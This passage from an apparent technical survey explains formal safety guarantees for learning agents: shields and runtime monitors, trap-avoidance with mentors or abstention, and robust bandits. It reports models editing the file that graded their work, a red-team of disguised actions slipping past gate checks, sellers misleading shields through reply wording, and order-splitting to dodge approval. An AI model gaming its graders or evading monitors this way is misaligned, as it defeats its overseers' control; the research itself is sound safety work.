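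If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, this counts as a win for the agent in the game, and the guarantee no longer holds. A seller who debits €80 can therefore push the total over the cap. The plain spending cap doesn't have this weakness, because money leaves only through the agent's own payments. A shield that has to predict what sellers will do again depends on assumptions about them.

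The shield can either give the learner a list of permitted actions or replace an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it. The safety argument is the same in both cases and doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. Alshiekh and colleagues add that an algorithm that converges to the best policy without a shield still converges with one, as long as it has access to the shield's state. But this result holds only if the environment is a Markov decision process, which excludes sellers who learn.

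*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of game to language-model agents. The system uses a language model to translate a company's written manual into temporal logic, then solves the resulting game and marks which tool calls are unsafe and which bring the task closer to completion. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the translation is correct. Another model converts text from tools into labels that the shield can use, so in an open market a seller might be able to mislead the shield through the wording of a reply.

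### A bound for an agent that keeps learning

A recent preprint states a theorem for agents that go on learning after deployment. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, start from a frozen file that lists what the operator allows the agent to do. A hash function computes a short fingerprint of this file, which anyone can recompute to check that the file hasn't changed. Before each action, a gate estimates the action's effect, such as "writes to the audit log", and permits the action only if this effect is within the operator's ceiling. Only an update with the operator's signature can raise the ceiling. Over a run of n checks, the theorem states that

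$$\Pr[\text{some action exceeds the ceiling}]\le\delta_A(n)+\delta_{\text{impl}}+\delta_{\text{hash}}.$$

Here δ_A(n) bounds the probability that the gate underestimates an effect at least once in the n checks, δ_impl the probability that an action bypasses the gate, and δ_hash the probability that someone substitutes a different file with the same fingerprint.

If none of these failures occurs, every action's true effect is within the gate's estimate, and the estimate is within the ceiling. A violation therefore requires at least one failure, so by the union bound, the probability of a violation is at most the sum of the failure probabilities. The proof assumes that the learned parts of the agent can't write to the file, the signatures or the gate, so learning can change only which actions the agent proposes.

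The union bound also applies to individual checks. Suppose the purchasing agent's payment system makes 10,000 checks, and each fails with probability at most one in a million. The probability that any of them fails is then at most 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01, or 1%, even if the failures aren't independent. The chance that the agent bypasses the checks has to be added, so if it has a 0.5% chance of getting hold of another means of payment, the bound rises to 1.5%. After a million checks, the bound on check failures alone reaches 100% and is useless.

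Qin and colleagues argue that the remaining problem no longer grows with the agent's competence, because the gate doesn't learn. This is true only if δ_A(n) covers the hardest proposals any agent could make. A more capable agent, or one that follows a seller's hidden instructions, may find the actions whose effects the gate misjudges. A failure rate measured on ordinary purchases doesn't rule this out.

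They tested the gate with two small language models that repaired software while the test environment kept reporting failure. Without the gate, the models edited the file that graded their work in 27% and 31% of runs, and each did so in all 12 runs of its hardest task. With the gate, no such edit went through. They then made 32 attempts to get forbidden effects past the gate, trying four kinds of effect in eight disguises each.

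| Type of check | Share of attempts it let through |
|---|---|
| Blocklist of names and stated intentions | 75% |
| Search for forbidden text | 50% |
| Analysis of file paths before execution | 25% |
| The same, plus tracing of files opened during execution | 0% |

The order of these results is informative, but the observed zero can't be used as the value of δ_A(n). Even if the 32 attempts were a random sample, seeing no failures would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 9%, and supporting a rate of one in a million would take about three million attempts without a failure. Showing that a rate is that small usually requires a proof, which is easy for a check that compares a price with a cap and much harder for one that predicts what a piece of code will do. Qin and colleagues don't claim to have a sound check for fully open sets of actions.

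### Harm through permitted actions

The cap limits only how much the agent spends, so the agent can pay €2,000 a day for worthless goods without exceeding it. If the company reviews purchases once a week, a seller who can deceive the agent can take up to €14,000 before anyone looks. The cap also doesn't prevent false refund claims or the disclosure of confidential information, which cost nothing at the time.

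Harm can also come from a combination of actions that are each acceptable. If purchases above €500 must go to a manager, the agent can avoid this by splitting a €1,500 order into three. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans medical evacuation flights. It requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each step looks acceptable alone, but the free text of the cargo list mentions ammunition, and carrying ammunition under the medical marking is a violation. To detect it, a monitor has to record the marking, track the aircraft's location and check the text. In the paper's simulations, monitors for place, time and text stopped every attack when used together, but any one or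 two of them let a substantial share through.

A combination of monitors still covers only the violations that someone has thought to define. Qin and colleagues give the example of reading a secret and then sending a message, both of which an operator may permit. Their gate refuses the pair only because it treats the flow of secret data into a message as a separate effect.

### What shielding costs

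A shield can reduce performance by blocking useful actions or leaving the agent without a way forward. In a closed-loop simulation by Kekatos and colleagues, an agent that didn't know the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without the shield and in none with it. After a refusal, only about four episodes in five ended in a compliant outcome. Anand and colleagues report that agents under other guards often kept repeating the same blocked call.

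Telling the agent what it may do next seems to help. Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed in line with the manual in all five runs. In one domain, the open-weight model Gemma 4 did this for 51% of tasks without a shield, 62% with fixed blocking rules and 72% with *MENTOR*, which also suggests a permitted next step. With a guard that relied on another language model's judgement, the share was 28%. These figures have standard errors of about 7 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

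Planning ahead can help too. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent first writes a plan, an automatic verifier checks it against the rules, and a monitor blocks any later step that breaks them. On 207 tasks with four language models, no run violated the formal rules, and the average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. *Soteria* and *MENTOR* both count a run as successful only if it obeys the rules, which favours shields in their comparisons. But a shield can also help with the task itself. In one case described in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), simple checks raised task success by blocking actions that would have corrupted a database beyond recovery.

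The time a check adds depends mostly on whether it uses a language model. *AgentBouncer* (2026) reports that asking a model to judge critical system calls raised the cost of programming tasks by 38% and the average time from 60 to 108 seconds, whereas a rule-based system added very little time. In *VIGIL* (2026), the check itself took 0.27 seconds, and a single call to a language model accounted for over 90% of the 4.38 seconds the system added per run. A spending cap needs only an addition and two comparisons per purchase. Its main drawback is that the agent has to decline good offers above €500 or pass them to a person.

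## Guarantees when mistakes cannot be undone

A spending cap limits how much the purchasing agent can spend, but some mistakes do harm beyond the money spent. A marketplace may ban the company for life after one disputed order, or an exclusive contract may tie it to a supplier who never delivers. Such a state is a trap, which means the agent cannot leave it and loses reward forever. If the environment may contain traps, no learning algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret without further assumptions. The known remedies assume that the agent can always recover, that it can ask a mentor (a trusted adviser), or that it can safely decline to act.

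### Why traps rule out sublinear regret

Suppose the agent must sign an exclusive contract with supplier A or supplier B before its first order, and can never end it. In one possible market, A delivers goods worth a reward of 1 in each of T rounds and B delivers nothing. In the other, B delivers and A doesn't. The agent has no information about which market it is in, so it signs with A with the same probability p in both. A fully informed agent would earn T in either market, so the expected regret is

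$$T-pT=(1-p)T\ \text{ if A delivers},\qquad T-(1-p)T=pT\ \text{ if B delivers}.$$

These add up to T, so the regret is at least T/2 in one of the two markets. Tossing a coin achieves exactly T/2. No algorithm can do better, because anything the agent learns after signing comes too late to change its choice. The bound is higher with more suppliers. If only one of ten delivers, there is a market where the agent picks the right one with probability at most 1/10, so its regret there is at least 0.9T.

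*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments to show that sublinear regret can be impossible even when the agent considers only two possibilities.

A partner with a long memory can create a trap even when the rules of the game contain none. Suppose the agent plays T rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner who either is always honest or plays grim trigger, which means being honest until the agent first cheats and cheating in every round after that. Both partners behave identically until the agent first cheats, so the round n in which it first cheats doesn't depend on which partner it has. If the partner is always honest, the agent should have cheated from the start, and it loses 2 in each of the n − 1 rounds before it did. If the partner plays grim trigger, the agent should have waited until the last round, and it loses 2 in each of the T −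 n rounds that remain. The two regrets add up to at least 2(T − 1), so one of them is at least T − 1. The same bound holds for expected regret if the agent chooses n at random. An agent that never cheats has a regret of 2T against the honest partner.

### The danger of eventual optimality

A designer could ask for less, and require only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This property is called asymptotic optimality. An agent with policy π has the strong form if, in every environment ν of a class,

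$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Here h_{<t} is the history before step t, V^π is the expected discounted reward from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V* is that value for the best policy. In the weak form, only the average over time of the gap between V* and V^π has to go to zero. Under both forms, past disasters do not count against the agent. An agent permanently bound to a supplier who never delivers counts as optimal, because no other policy could do better from there.

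Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even the modest aim of asymptotic optimality is dangerous. They consider the class of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy. They also assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's expected future reward never approaches the maximum of 1.

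Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to any event, such as the agent's destruction. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a computable plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. If a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is in an environment without a heaven, then with probability 1 the event either happens or is not accessible infinitely often. When the event is destruction, they call an agent that can no longer reach it "incapacitated". They prove the same result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, except that the recurring situation must make up a positive share of all steps.

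The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything. One plan might be to sign whatever contract a new supplier offers. The class includes a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has carried out this plan 100 times, and then pays the maximum reward forever. An agent that stopped after 99 times would have the same experiences in both environments. In the second one, it would repeatedly have the chance to secure the maximum reward and never take it, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal there. The agent therefore can't stop after 99 times. The same argument works for every number, so the agent carries out the plan infinitely often. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of ruining it, the chance that it survives 500 separate attempts is below 0.7%, and this goes to zero as the attempts continue.

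The theorem doesn't predict when the disaster will happen. It also depends on the size of the class, because an agent that could rule out the imagined heavens in advance would have no reason to look for them. And incapacity isn't always bad, since a company may want a shield that makes payments above €500 inaccessible. But the result does cover real algorithms. Cohen and colleagues report that every known agent of this kind, including the Thompson sampling agent whose convergence Leike proved, tries everything, with or without a heaven.

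An agent that maximises its expected reward under its own beliefs may avoid irreversible mistakes by ceasing to explore. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to that date never coming. After a failed attempt at step 100, this probability has risen to about 99%, and one more attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stays with the certain 0.5. It may therefore miss the higher reward for ever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. Its caution depends on its initial beliefs.

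### Environments in which the agent can always recover

The most common assumption is that the environment is communicating, which means that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. A bad choice then loses the agent only the time it takes to get back. The bound of order dS√(At) that Leike quotes relies on this assumption. Here d is usually the diameter, which is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this average is largest.

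Slow recovery makes the bound much weaker. In the earlier example, where the diameter d was 5, the bound took a million steps to fall to 0.1 per step. If settling a dispute with a supplier raises d to 30, the bound takes 36 million steps to fall that far. If there is a trap, d is infinite and the bound gives no information.

Other theorems assume that the environment resets at the start of each episode. This suits a simulator, but a company can't reset its bank balance or its reputation.

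Simplifying assumptions often do little harm in practice. For example, an algorithm designed for normally distributed noise may work almost as well with other kinds of noise. Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming recoverability is different because it excludes catastrophes from the analysis. Kosoy adds that algorithms with sublinear regret in broad enough trap-free classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, since they keep trying actions at random.

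### A mentor who never enters a trap

An agent can learn about dangerous actions without trying them if it has a mentor. In Kosoy's model, the agent can delegate any decision to the mentor and watch what it does. In every state, the mentor must never take an action that lowers the best long-run reward still achievable, and must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some ε. The mentor doesn't have to perform well overall. For example, if every action is safe, a mentor that chooses at random meets both conditions as long as ε is small enough.

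The agent keeps a list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the mentor's habits. From time to time it draws one at random according to its current beliefs and works out the best action under it. It takes that action itself only if the mentor might take it in the same state under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise it delegates to the mentor. The agent is safe as long as the true hypothesis stays on the list, because it then takes only actions that the mentor might take, and the mentor never enters a trap. Delegating also helps the agent discard wrong hypotheses, because the hypotheses differ on whether the mentor would ever take the action, and the agent can compare them with what the mentor does.

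An agent with discount factor γ looks ahead roughly H = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Kosoy proves that total regret grows at most as H^(3/4) and that, with high probability, the number of delegations grows at most as H^(1/4). For H = 10,000, the bounds are 1,000 and 10, ignoring constant factors.

Those factors are large. With 10 hypotheses, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, and taking the theorem's unspecified constant as 1, the bound on regret per round doesn't fall to 0.1 until H exceeds 300 billion. The theorem also requires finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. One of the hypotheses must be true, and the designer has to fix H in advance. But regret is measured against the best policy, so the agent can do much better than its mentor.

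### Pessimism about the unprecedented

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows any countable set of models of the world and does not require a finite set of states. The agent takes the models it considers most probable, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of those models. To decide whether to consult the mentor, it samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and asks for help if the mentor would do better under them by more than a random margin. It also consults the mentor whenever every policy has a worst-case expected reward of zero.

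They prove that the agent's own policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's in the long run, and that the probability of asking goes to zero. Their safety result concerns any event E that hasn't happened yet and that a program in a suitable complexity class can recognise. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes E for the first time, though the mentor might. Here w(μ) is the initial belief in the true model μ. The constant c_E compares it with the initial belief in a second model, which matches μ until E happens and gives zero reward ever after.

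Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the agent's belief in the second stays a fixed fraction of its belief in the first. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always considers the second model, and any policy that causes E immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers another policy, or asks the mentor if there is none. It does this without anyone telling it that E is bad or describing E.

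One drawback is that β may have to be very close to 1. If the agent initially gives the true model a probability of 1% and the second model a tenth of that, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99995. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor make every decision for an initial period can raise the agent's belief in the true model. The agent is also an idealisation, because nobody can compute its beliefs for a rich list of models and the true model must be on the list. The theorem gives no limit on how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

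Even a highly pessimistic agent does more than imitate its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two harmless sellers, and an order is worth 1 from one seller and 0.5 from the other. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent picks the better seller more than half the time, whatever its level of pessimism β.

### Asking only about unfamiliar cases

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces beliefs about the whole environment with a measure of similarity between cases. In each round, the agent sees a case x, which is a list of n numbers such as the price, the size of the order and the seller's age. It then either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff μ_t(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The product of these chances is the probability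 of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds.

Low average risk isn't enough when mistakes cannot be undone. If an agent runs a 1/√T risk of catastrophe in each of T rounds, its average risk goes to zero as T grows. But when T is 10,000, the risk is 1% per round, and the chance of surviving every round is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as T increases.

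Their central assumption, called local generalization, is that

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

where π^m is the mentor's policy, x′ is another case and L is a constant. The left side is the change in risk when the agent uses in x the answer that the mentor would give in x′. If L is 0.1 and the two cases are 0.02 apart, the borrowed answer adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk.

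Similarity alone doesn't keep the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues divide the range of cases into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L equal to 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It then has no answer for at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there. A wrong guess is fatal with an average probability of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of survival is around 0.001%, while the mentor would certainly survive. In general, if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value.

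The mentor's policy must therefore also be simple enough to learn and belong to a class of policies that the agent knows. If an adversary chooses the cases, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. For a mentor who approves every order below some fixed price between €0 and €500, the dimension is about 15 if prices are in whole cents, because the learner can halve the range with each mistake. It would be infinite if prices could be any real number. A weaker condition, finite VC dimension, is enough if nobody can concentrate the cases too narrowly, but a seller who writes its own offers can concentrate them that way.

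Under these conditions, the algorithm runs an ordinary learner that predicts what the mentor would do. It acts on a prediction only if the mentor chose the same action in an earlier case within a set distance of the current one. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The learner makes few mistakes, and the distance rule limits the risk each one adds, so the total added risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). The number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

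This result covers only the avoidance of catastrophe, which an agent that buys nothing may also achieve. A second paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the approach to earning reward in Markov decision processes with traps and infinitely many states. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor avoids, the reward it loses in every later round therefore counts toward its regret. A fall adds at most T to the regret, so an agent whose total added risk goes to zero has sublinear regret. The algorithm works without observing rewards.

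Both the regret and the number of questions are on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This is sublinear for every n, but close to linear when a case has many features. The table gives the resulting share of orders that go to the mentor, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Features per case | Share referred over 10,000 orders | Share referred over 1,000,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
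| 3 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 66% | 53% |

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs exact distances between cases, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and it assumes that the agent observes the full state. Unlike the guarantee for Kosoy's agent, this one is only relative to the mentor, so if the mentor reliably overpays, the agent may too.

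### Declining to act, without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026; first released in October 2025) studies an agent that has nobody to ask, as may happen in a company with thousands of agents and too few managers to assign one to each. In each case, the agent can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy earns a positive reward in one familiar case, placed at the origin, and the distance ‖x‖ measures how unusual a case x is. The policy's reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the cases are drawn independently from one distribution.

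Their first impossibility result applies to any algorithm that always commits in the first round. Such an algorithm has infinite expected regret when the reward for committing is 1 − L‖x‖ and the distribution has such heavy tails that the average distance is infinite. Standard algorithms for this kind of problem always commit in the first round because they begin by trying every action once.

Caution can also leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Suppose every case lies at distance T from the origin, and committing is worth either 1 in every case or 1 − LT in every case. The agent can't tell which until it commits, because abstaining always yields 0. Let q be the probability that it ever commits. Its regret is at least (1 − q)T if committing is good and at least q(LT − 1) if it is bad. The average of these two bounds is at least half the smaller of T and LT − 1, so regret grows linearly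 with T in one of the two situations. This is the contract problem again, except that the agent can now choose to lose by missing a good opportunity instead of by ruining itself.

For a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm with sublinear regret. It abstains whenever a case is more than about ln T from the origin, and divides the region inside into small cubes. Within a cube it keeps committing until the results show, with a margin for noise and for variation inside the cube, that committing loses on average. Its expected regret is of the order of

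$$(L+\sigma^2)\,(\ln T)^{n+1}\,T^{1-1/(n+2)}+\bar\nu(\ln T)\,T,$$

where σ² measures the noise in the rewards and ν̄(R) is the probability that a case lies at distance R or more. The second term is the price of ignoring unusual cases, some of which would have been profitable.

An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T over T rounds, so the bound is useful only when it is below T. With one feature, L + σ² equal to 1, a constant factor of 1 and no unusual cases, the bound falls below T only after about 25 million rounds. The algorithm also needs L and σ² as inputs. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model contains no true traps, since any single loss becomes negligible if T is large enough. The model therefore doesn't cover losses that prevent the agent from continuing, such as one that bankrupts a company.

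### When the seller is unknown

An unknown seller can undermine each of these assumptions. Recoverability fails if the seller remembers past interactions. A seller who has learned the highest price the company will pay can't be made to forget it, and one that plays grim trigger turns a single disputed refund into a permanent loss. The agent can't check for this beforehand because it can't observe the seller's memory.

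A manager acting as the agent's mentor may never have dealt with the seller either. Kosoy requires that the mentor's chance of entering a trap be exactly zero, and a manager who is guessing about a stranger cannot guarantee that. If the manager wrongly approves one contract, the agent may also conclude that the manager considers similar contracts safe and sign the next one without asking. The manager could avoid this by refusing all unknown sellers. The guarantee would then hold relative to a mentor who never buys from strangers, and an agent that matches this mentor is of little use in an open market.

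Cohen and Hutter's agent handles a first meeting better, because the first purchase from a given seller is an unprecedented event. If β is high enough, the agent probably leaves that purchase to the mentor. But the required β depends on the initial probability the agent gives to this particular purchase being ruinous, and its probabilities have to add up to 1. With 1,000 sellers, at least one of these possibilities gets a probability of no more than 0.1%. After the first purchase there is a precedent, so the theorem no longer covers a second purchase from that seller.

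Local generalization is vulnerable to a seller who imitates a trusted one. Suppose a fraudulent offer differs from an honest one by a single character in the account name, which the agent measures as a distance of 0.001. Suppose also that accepting the fraudulent offer lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1 to 0.1. A mentor who notices the character would decline. The assumption then holds only if L is at least 900, and the regret bound grows in proportion to L. If the two offers look identical to both the agent and the mentor, the assumption and the theorem both hold, but the mentor accepts the fraudulent offer too, so the agent can be cheated and still have no regret relative to the mentor.

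The abstaining agent has no mentor who could make the same error. It relies on past results from similar cases, which a seller can supply. If 1,000 small orders bring an average reward of 0.5 and the seller then keeps the payment for a large one, at a reward of −200, the average for that kind of offer is still about 0.3, so the agent goes on buying. The average would turn negative only after the third such theft.

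## Guarantees when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses

Leike's theorem on Thompson sampling and the guarantees for Kosoy's delegating agent and Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent all assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right. This assumption, called realizability, is very hard to satisfy in an open market, because one of the purchasing agent's hypotheses would have to give the correct probability of every delivery by every seller after every possible history.

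### What realizability guarantees

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability, and updates these probabilities as results come in. Let w(μ) be the prior probability of the true environment μ. Expected regret against the best policy for an environment is never negative, so one term of the prior-weighted average can't exceed the whole average. This gives

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\mu)\le\frac{1}{w(\mu)}\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\text{Regret}(\pi,\nu).$$

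If the agent's regret averaged over its prior is 0.001 per order and it gave the true environment a prior probability of 1%, its regret in that environment is at most 0.1 per order. A Bayesian agent, which maximises expected reward under its prior, also minimises this average. So if some policy achieves sublinear regret in every environment on the list, the Bayesian agent does too. Traps can make such a policy impossible.

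If w(μ) is zero, the inequality gives no information, and the agent can fail badly. Suppose the agent believes that each seller ships good products at some fixed rate, initially considers all rates equally likely, and can read public delivery records. After h good deliveries out of N, it estimates the chance that the next is good as (h + 1)/(N + 2). One seller's deliveries come in runs of 1 good, 2 bad, 4 good, 8 bad and so on. After 127 deliveries, 85 of them good, the estimate is 86/129, or two thirds. The next 128 deliveries are all bad, but the estimate falls to one half only after 43 of them. Because each run is twice as long as the last, the estimate never converges.

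Low regret in the listed environments also doesn't guarantee low regret in others. Suppose the listed environments are those where each delivery is independently late with a fixed probability, and the agent can pay a surcharge for a carrier that is no better than the standard one. It pays as long as deliveries strictly alternate between late and on time, starting with late, and never pays again after the first exception. In every listed environment, it pays the surcharge on fewer than 2.2 orders on average, so its regret is tiny. But if a warehouse ships every second order late, starting with the first, the agent pays on every order. This rule is contrived, but a regret bound for the listed environments doesn't exclude it.

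### Counterparties as complex as the learner

Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomical number of states. A seller that can predict the agent creates a logical obstacle too. Suppose the agent's hypotheses are all the seller programs that need at most a million steps per decision, and the agent runs all of them before it chooses. A seller that predicts the agent by running a copy of it needs more than a million steps, so it isn't among the hypotheses. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the agent's own calculation then takes longer, and so does the seller's.

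In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) conclude that realizability works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment. It fails if two agents run similar source code, and it is hard to achieve for two learners at once, which is known as the grain of truth problem.

However, a learner doesn't always need to simulate its counterparty. If only two sellers are possible, the agent may be able to tell them apart after a few deliveries even though it couldn't run either seller's program. Supporters of research on unrealizable learning reply that such cases are rare in practice. A designer who doesn't already know much about the world needs a very broad list of hypotheses, and a list that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses infeasible to evaluate.

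### Agnostic learning

An agnostic guarantee assumes nothing about the environment and compares the learner with the best policy in a chosen class. The simplest setting is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions, or "arms", and sees only the result of that choice. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) quotes a bound of order √(KT) on regret against the best single arm, for K arms and T rounds, when an adversary sets the rewards. Ignoring constants, a learner choosing among ten sellers for each of 10,000 orders would have a regret bound of about 316, or 0.03 per order.

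The guarantee becomes much weaker for large classes. Suppose a policy for negotiating with a seller consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences earns a discount. A learner that gets no hints along the way needs about half a million attempts on average to find it. If each policy counts as an arm, the bound falls to 0.1 per negotiation only after about 105 million negotiations. Kosoy and Pathak note that impossibility results are easy to prove for infinite classes, and that agnostic reinforcement learning usually needs an infeasible amount of data. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of multi-step problems in which regret against the best choice in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of steps.

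Learning can be computationally infeasible even when there is enough data. Suppose an agent must learn to predict whether a manager would approve an order, by comparing a weighted sum of the order's features with a threshold. If some set of weights reproduces the manager's decisions perfectly, linear programming finds one in polynomial time, which grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. If no perfect set exists, researchers believe that finding weights nearly as accurate as the best ones is infeasible in general. Kosoy and Pathak report that many natural learning problems are easy in the realizable case and computationally intractable in the agnostic one.

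Some theorems allow the list of hypotheses to be slightly wrong. Their regret bounds include an extra term proportional to T and to the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy object that the approximation usually has to be good in every state, whereas realistic approximations are good only in certain regions. A model of a seller might be accurate for small orders but useless for the first large one.

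### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

The other remedy is to let each hypothesis describe only some features of the environment. Each hypothesis is then a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. The agent values each action by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and chooses the action with the highest value. It does not assign probabilities to the distributions themselves.

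Suppose a dealer has two used machines, each sound with probability 1/2 independently of the other, and offers the agent one of them. Buying a sound machine gives a reward of 1.1, and buying a faulty one gives −1. An agent that assumes the dealer picks at random calculates an expected reward of 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, so it buys. But a dealer who knows which machines are faulty can offer a faulty one whenever at least one is faulty. The offered machine is then sound only if both are, which has probability 1/4, and the expected reward of buying is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475. An agent that doesn't know how the dealer chooses can use a credal set in which the probability that the offered machine is sound ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. Buying then has a worst-case expected reward of −0.475 and declining gives 0, so the agent declines.

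Infra-Bayesianism extends this idea to agents that learn. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes it as a theory for analysing reinforcement learning without assuming that the true environment is among the hypotheses. The theory is part of her learning-theoretic research programme, which aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents as a basis for aligning AI with human interests. The programme starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, and tries to fix its main defects. AIXI is uncomputable, it has no regret bound because its environments include traps, and its hypotheses can't include another AIXI.

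### The robust bandit protocol

Kosoy introduced a simple learning problem with credal sets called imprecise bandits, which later papers renamed robust bandits. Kosoy and Pathak define it as a set of arms, a set of possible outcomes, a known reward function r and a list H of hypotheses. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every arm. A learner and an adversary play T rounds.

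1. Before the first round, the adversary picks the true hypothesis h* from H. The learner knows the list but not the choice.
2. In round t, the learner picks an arm x_t.
3. The adversary picks any distribution P_t in the credal set h*(x_t). It can take the whole history into account.
4. Chance draws an outcome y_t from P_t, and the learner sees it.
5. The learner receives the reward r(x_t, y_t).

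The benchmark V* is the most that someone who knew h*, but not the adversary's choices, could secure per round:

$$v^*(x)=\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)],\qquad V^*=\max_x v^*(x),$$

$$R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\right].$$

Suppose the true hypothesis allows arm A any mean reward from 0.4 to 0.9, and arm B any mean from 0.5 to 0.6. The worst cases are 0.4 and 0.5, so V* is 0.5. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that always chooses B and averages 0.5 has zero regret, even if A would have given a reward of 0.9 every time and the agent missed a total reward of 400. A theorem that bounds R_T therefore guarantees only about 0.5 per round here.

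The guarantee improves if the list also contains a narrower hypothesis that is true. Suppose another hypothesis confines A's mean to between 0.8 and 0.9, and A always stays in that range. Both hypotheses are then true, so an agent with low regret under each must average at least about 0.8. As Appel and Kosoy note, the most favourable true hypothesis determines the guarantee. But the narrower hypothesis is true only if A would stay in the range after every possible history. For example, a seller who delivers at 0.9 until the agent relies on them, and then drops to 0.4, satisfies only the wider hypothesis.

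With only two arms, an agnostic algorithm does better. If A pays 0.9 in every round, an algorithm with low regret against the best single arm averages close to 0.9. Low regret against the best single arm also implies low robust regret, because in every round the arm with the best worst case would have paid at least V* on average. Kosoy and Pathak use this reduction for any finite set of arms. Robust regret, the weaker benchmark, becomes useful when agnostic learning is infeasible, for example when the arms are all possible combinations of price and quantity.

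The method still assumes that some hypothesis on the list is true, but this assumption is much easier to satisfy when a hypothesis can leave parts of the environment's behavior unspecified. A designer can even include the hypothesis that anything may happen, which is always true and has the maxmin value as its benchmark.

In the prisoner's dilemma, partial hypotheses can close most of the gap between the maxmin value of 1 per round and the 3 that two honest players each earn. Appel and Kosoy allow an arm to be a whole strategy for an episode of many rounds. Suppose each episode has 100 rounds, and the hypothesis is that the partner stays honest as long as the agent has not cheated earlier in that episode. The hypothesis doesn't limit what the partner does after the agent first cheats, so it covers both tit-for-tat and grim trigger if they start afresh in each episode. The agent's best guarantee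 under this hypothesis is 302 per episode, which it gets by being honest for 99 rounds and cheating in the last. If the partner may do anything, the best guarantee is 100. The hypothesis is false for a partner who remembers the last round and begins the next episode by cheating.

### Results on regret and computation

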